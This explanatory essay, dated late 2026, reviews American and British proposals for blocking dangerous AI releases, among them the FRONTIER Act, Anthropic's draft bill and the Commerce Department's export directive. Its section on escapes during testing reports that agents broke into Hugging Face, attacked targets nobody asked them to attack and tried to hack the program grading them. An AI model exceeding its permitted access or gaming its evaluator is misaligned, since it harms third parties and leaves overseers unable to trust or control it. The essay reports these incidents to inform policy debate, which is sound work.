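The United States has no law written to stop the release of a dangerous AI model. California can fine a large developer that breaks the rules it has published for itself, and CAISI can test a model if the developer agrees, but neither can make a company delay a release. In June 2026, the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic each set out a position on whether the government should have that power. By the middle of that month, the government had already forced two models offline by other means.

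### Three positions in June

An executive order of 2 June, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order was voluntary and did not require a licence, so a company could decline, or accept and then release the model regardless of what the testers found. Its main practical benefit was time for testing. A month is long enough to find flaws, fix them and test again, but the order also allowed developers to give access only two days before release.

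OpenAI called the order an important step and published its own plan the next day. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on the state laws, with a stronger CAISI as the main federal body for frontier safety. Developers would have to let CAISI evaluate their models, but CAISI could not veto a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, a developer could release the model.

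A compulsory test without a veto would still have some force. If CAISI warned that a model could help people sabotage power stations and the company released it anyway, victims of a later attack could show the warning to a jury as strong evidence of negligence. The deadline is harder to defend. It reasonably protects companies from delays at an understaffed agency, but the newest and strangest models are likely to take longest to test, so they are the ones a company would be most likely to release without an official finding.

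Anthropic went further in its June framework, which held that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It gave lawmakers a range of options. In the most detailed one, an agency would read the developer's reports and those of an independent evaluator, and could act in four situations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
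- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards switched on.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The first three situations matter most because the agency could block the next model over inadequate testing without proving that the model was dangerous.

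Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for every remedy. If a catastrophe was imminent, the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a judge upheld it. Lawmakers could also require it to treat equally capable models alike and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. That last restriction has a serious drawback, because the agency could not act if government testers with classified knowledge of weapons found a danger that the private evaluator had missed.

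### The export-control directive

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to people "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and a US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter. Anthropic had released Fable to the public only that week. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes Fable as a limited version of Mythos, which the company had restricted to a small group of users because of its hacking ability.

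Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans. The order covered foreign citizens in the United States as well as abroad, and a company that sells access over the internet seldom knows its customers' citizenship. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls to verify their users' nationality.

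The speed of the shutdown gave other developers reason for alarm. Anthropic received the directive on Friday afternoon, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, and announced the same day that the models were offline. Export controls also gave developers no safety standard to meet before release, because they govern who may receive a technology. A rival with a similar model therefore could not know what would keep it on the market.

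Anthropic objected to how the government had handled the matter, but not to the government having such a power. In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it wanted "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". There is also a case for what the officials did if they believed that a model released that week could help foreign hackers, because the voluntary order signed ten days earlier gave them no way to act and Congress would have taken months at best. Anthropic's Fable line continued, and Epoch AI records the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

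Until the directive in June, developers could reasonably think that nobody in Washington could stop a release without a new law. After it, a new law with hearings and time limits might protect them better than no law.

### Escapes during testing

During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and other developers' models carried out similar break-ins. An official whose only power was to block releases could not have prevented these incidents, because they happened before any release decision.

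The incidents led both leading companies to change their positions. OpenAI's June blueprint focused on evaluating models before release. By early September, the company also wanted rules for training and testing, and for when development should slow or stop.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed his position and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on the risks can keep up. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls the essay a real reversal and describes his two reasons. The first was that AI systems across the industry, including at Anthropic, had begun to improve the next generation of AI systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack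 and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried about what a more capable swarm with the same faults might do.

Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and talks with China on AI safety while the United States kept its export controls. Anthropic promised to take the first step by itself. The second needs a government because one company can't slow its rivals, which is the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to pause. A limit on everyone would also tend to preserve the lead of the companies already in front. This doesn't reduce the danger, but it is a reason to watch how lawmakers write the limit.

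### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most developed American proposal for stopping a model is in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with five cosponsors, among them the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office sets out a procedure for emergency orders, which the secretary of commerce would issue:

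1. An outside verifier that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close for that. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
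4. Each order must state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. Once the developer meets those conditions, or the risk passes, the secretary must lift the order.
5. The developer can demand a fast administrative hearing, where the secretary has the burden of justifying the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal from there.
6. Congress receives a copy of every order, and a report twice a year on how the secretary has used the power.

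If a final order immediately followed a provisional one, a model could be off the market for 135 days (45 + 90) before the secretary had to make a second finding. The power also covers development and internal use, so the secretary could restrict a model still in testing. The European Commission's lawyers may have to argue in court that its powers extend that far.

A developer that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. That is far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation, but it may not be enough by itself. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in:

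$20 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $55 million a day

If most of that came from the banned model, the company could pay the fine every day and still make more money by keeping the model on sale. The bill therefore also makes wilful violations a crime, which executives can't treat as a business expense.

In return, developers would get a guarantee that this procedure is the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. After June, this may be the clause that matters most to Anthropic, but it is unclear whether it would have prevented the directive. The Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls, and a future secretary could argue that keeping a model from foreigners has nothing to do with catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

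### Licensed verifiers and state laws

The secretary would depend heavily on the private verifiers that the largest developers must hire. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write rules for licensing them. A verifier could read a developer's unredacted records at any time. It could also subcontract specialised work, such as testing whether a model could help with biological weapons, but would remain responsible for the result. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards met the bill's standard, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

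In exchange for these federal duties, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws with such obligations. Roll Call reported that the June draft would have displaced state laws for three years; the summary of the July bill gives no end date.

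States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, and their protections for children. Negligence claims fall under general law, so families like the Raines could presumably still sue. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports and to enforce the transparency and verification duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Illinois would lose the power to write its own audit rule but could punish a company that ignored the federal one. That might be a good trade for a state with a small staff, but a state that wanted stricter rules than Congress's could not adopt them.

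### Talks in the Senate

Senators were working on a separate bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks, according to Stan, whose account draws on Reuters. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

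The duty of care in these talks differs from the one in a negligence suit, where a jury judges a company's care after someone is hurt. Senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would let an official demand the evidence while the model was still being built. The negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether injured people could also sue over a breach.

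Senators disagreed mainly over who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any deal had to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Gold (2026) reported on 11 September in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators also disagreed over how far the bill should go, although it was still the most likely route to a law that year. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), President Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement even harder.

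Two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, Solender (2026) reported on 15 September in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Opponents also blocked a bill to give the government access to new models for 45 days. Developers were offering at most 30 days under the June order.

On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz had already cancelled one committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He now said any new session would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan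 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

### The September accord

In late September, the White House filled some of the gap with another voluntary arrangement, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

An accord can spread a practice quickly because no committee has to vote on it, and it suits a technology whose tests change every few months. But it gives nobody the power to stop a release. If an evaluator working inside a company finds a serious danger and the company disagrees, the evaluator can publish its view, subject to the redactions it has agreed to, but the company can still release the model. The accord also has the least influence over a developer that never wanted to take part, and that developer may have the worst safeguards.

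### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Bloomberg's report, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), gave the same trigger.

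The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to issue the order, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

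| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | Federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Scale of harm | About 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed under federal rules | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
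| Updating the rules | Under secretary can write and revise them | Commerce Department can't set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| State laws on frontier AI | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports | Displaced on the same subjects; states also can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The draft angered safety advocates. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require the judge to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. That omission is odd, but it may matter less than he suggests, because a judge could reach the question only after hearing evidence of an imminent risk to more than 50 people and would be unlikely to ignore that risk.

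Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. At present, a state judge can at least consider an order under ordinary law, as one did in San Francisco in April when she blocked a single user's ChatGPT account. If the draft stops state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, and the federal process requires more proof, the public would have weaker protection than it does now.

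The best case for going to court first is what happened to Anthropic in June. A commerce secretary with a grudge could misuse the FRONTIER Act's provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. For a company that earned $20 billion a year from one model, 45 days offline would cost:

45 ÷ 365 × $20 billion ≈ $2.5 billion

Winning the hearing afterwards would not bring the customers back. Hashim, one of the draft's strongest critics, accepts that the draft looks like the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious administration. He also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will fail to enforce them against everyone.

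The acceptable delay depends on the kind of release. If a developer sells access to a closed model, a judge who takes a week can still have it switched off, although people may misuse it in the meantime. A week is too long if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A law could let the secretary act at once in either case and make the order lapse within days unless a judge confirmed it. Anthropic's June framework included a very similar option. According to Hashim and Stanciuc, the October draft instead required the secretary to go to court first.

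Anthropic's spokesperson said that its October bill represented the proposals in its June framework. Some parts did, such as court enforcement, but the framework had also said that Congress should displace state laws only if the federal rules met or exceeded its strongest proposals. Those proposals included letting an agency hold back a developer's next model when the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access. Under the bill, evaluators would vouch for their own qualifications, so it did not meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state laws.

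*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Within days, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### Whether the trigger would have caught the summer's incidents

One criticism of the draft was that no past incident would have met its trigger. No reported break-in had killed anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. California's emergency office had already decided that the Hugging Face hack fell below the similar threshold in SB 53.

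Most of California's reporting rule applies after harm has occurred, whereas the draft is based on risk, so the government could act before anyone was harmed. After the Hugging Face hack, the Commerce Department could have argued that a model which had escaped its developer's control and attacked another company was one of the dangers on the draft's list. It would then have needed to show that another escape could soon cause mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

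That would have been very difficult. Suppose officials expected ten similar escapes a year and thought that one in 200 would cause a disaster on that scale:

10 × 1/200 = 1/20, or about 5 percent a year

A judge might well decide that a 5 percent chance over the next year isn't "imminent", and the government would then be unable to act on a risk that no regulator would accept from a chemical plant. The British limit for an accident that kills 50 people is one in 5,000 a year, and a 5 percent chance is 250 times that. American statutes put 50 deaths on the same level as a $1 billion loss.

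The criticism is mostly right, but much of it also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses nearly the same figures. The House bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A secretary could therefore argue that the risk only has to exist now, even if the disaster is unlikely to happen this month, though a court might not agree.

The House bill's bigger advantage is its reporting rule. Trahan's office says the bill treats a "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, and its summary doesn't mention death or injury. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic's June framework kept California's version, in which a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The October draft may have improved on the June version, since Hashim praises its provisions on containment failures, security and automated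 AI research.

A high trigger makes sense for taking a whole model away from millions of users, but less sense for a narrow order, such as cutting one test's internet connection until the developer has repaired its containment. The company would lose days of work on one project, so a secretary who issued such an order by mistake would do little harm. Neither bill has a separate, lower trigger for narrow orders. Congress could add one without making it easier to shut down a commercial product for political reasons.

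### Who should write the standards

The backlash was also about who decides what a good evaluation is. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that without licences, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress replaces state safety laws with a federal system, that system must at least be able to evolve. Under Anthropic's draft, any stronger standard would need another act of Congress.

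A coalition went further in a letter, demanding that the government set the standards. David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, was among those who opposed that approach. OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for federal rules by then, so the dispute is not simply between companies and critics.

There are good reasons to be wary of official standards. An agency may fix a test in regulation just before researchers discover that models can recognise it, and small developers may have to pay for checks designed for the largest ones. Officials could also write a standard to hurt a company they dislike, which seems more plausible since June. But leaving standards to the evaluators would give that discretion to firms that need developers' business. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to publish each proposed rule and take comments on it before it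 took effect, so companies, unlike Anthropic in June, would at least see the standard in advance.

### From blocking releases to slowing research

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", and pacing the frontier. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, and each generation speeds up the next. Amodei also described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed some training.

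Limiting the speed of AI development would need a different kind of power from the one in either bill. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary restrict development only for 90 days at a time, and only where a particular model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A speed limit would apply even to companies whose models were individually safe, because the concern is how quickly the next ones arrive. Regulators would also need a way to measure speed. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic had too wide a range to be used to enforce a limit of, say, twice the old rate.

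Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay but thought it far too modest. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, more than the United States could manage alone because its lead over China is much shorter. He wanted an early pause in AI research and development, followed by hard negotiation with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful systems first.

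Both sides think the present pace is dangerous and that China's response limits what America can do. They disagree about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If a year or two of extra care is enough, a domestic law could provide most of it. If it takes ten years, a domestic law would mainly allow time to negotiate a treaty. Nobody has good evidence on how long it will take. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. So by December, the leaders of the field were asking for a kind of restraint that no bill before Congress would impose.

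### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testing bodies, but no British law requires developers to use it. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. In December, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a British bill.

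Burnham set out the plan on 30 November in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

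There is a sensible argument for this order. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a British law could do little about a model that escaped from a laboratory in California. Compulsory testing might also damage the institute's relationship with developers, which has worked fairly well. Companies now give the institute access that no law requires.

The institute's experience with GPT-5.5 suggests otherwise. A British law could have required OpenAI to supply a working copy of the repaired safeguards before the model went on sale in Britain. An international agreement would not replace such a law, because a government that has promised independent checks still needs a legal means of making companies submit to them. Parliament could pass a short bill on testing now and amend it if the G20 agrees on something better.

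### Where the bills stand

By 5 December 2026, none of the American proposals had become law.

- The FRONTIER Act was pending in a House committee.
- Cruz and Klobuchar had not announced a deal, and the weeks after the election were their last chance to move a Senate bill that year.
- Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had not become law, and the bill for 45 days of government access remained blocked.
- Anthropic's draft was still a discussion document that the company had promised to revise, and Amodei's November principles were an outline.

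The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Until a new law passes, American officials who want to see a model before its release have to rely on the voluntary June order, the September accord and CAISI's agreements with developers. To stop a release, they have the precedent of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.
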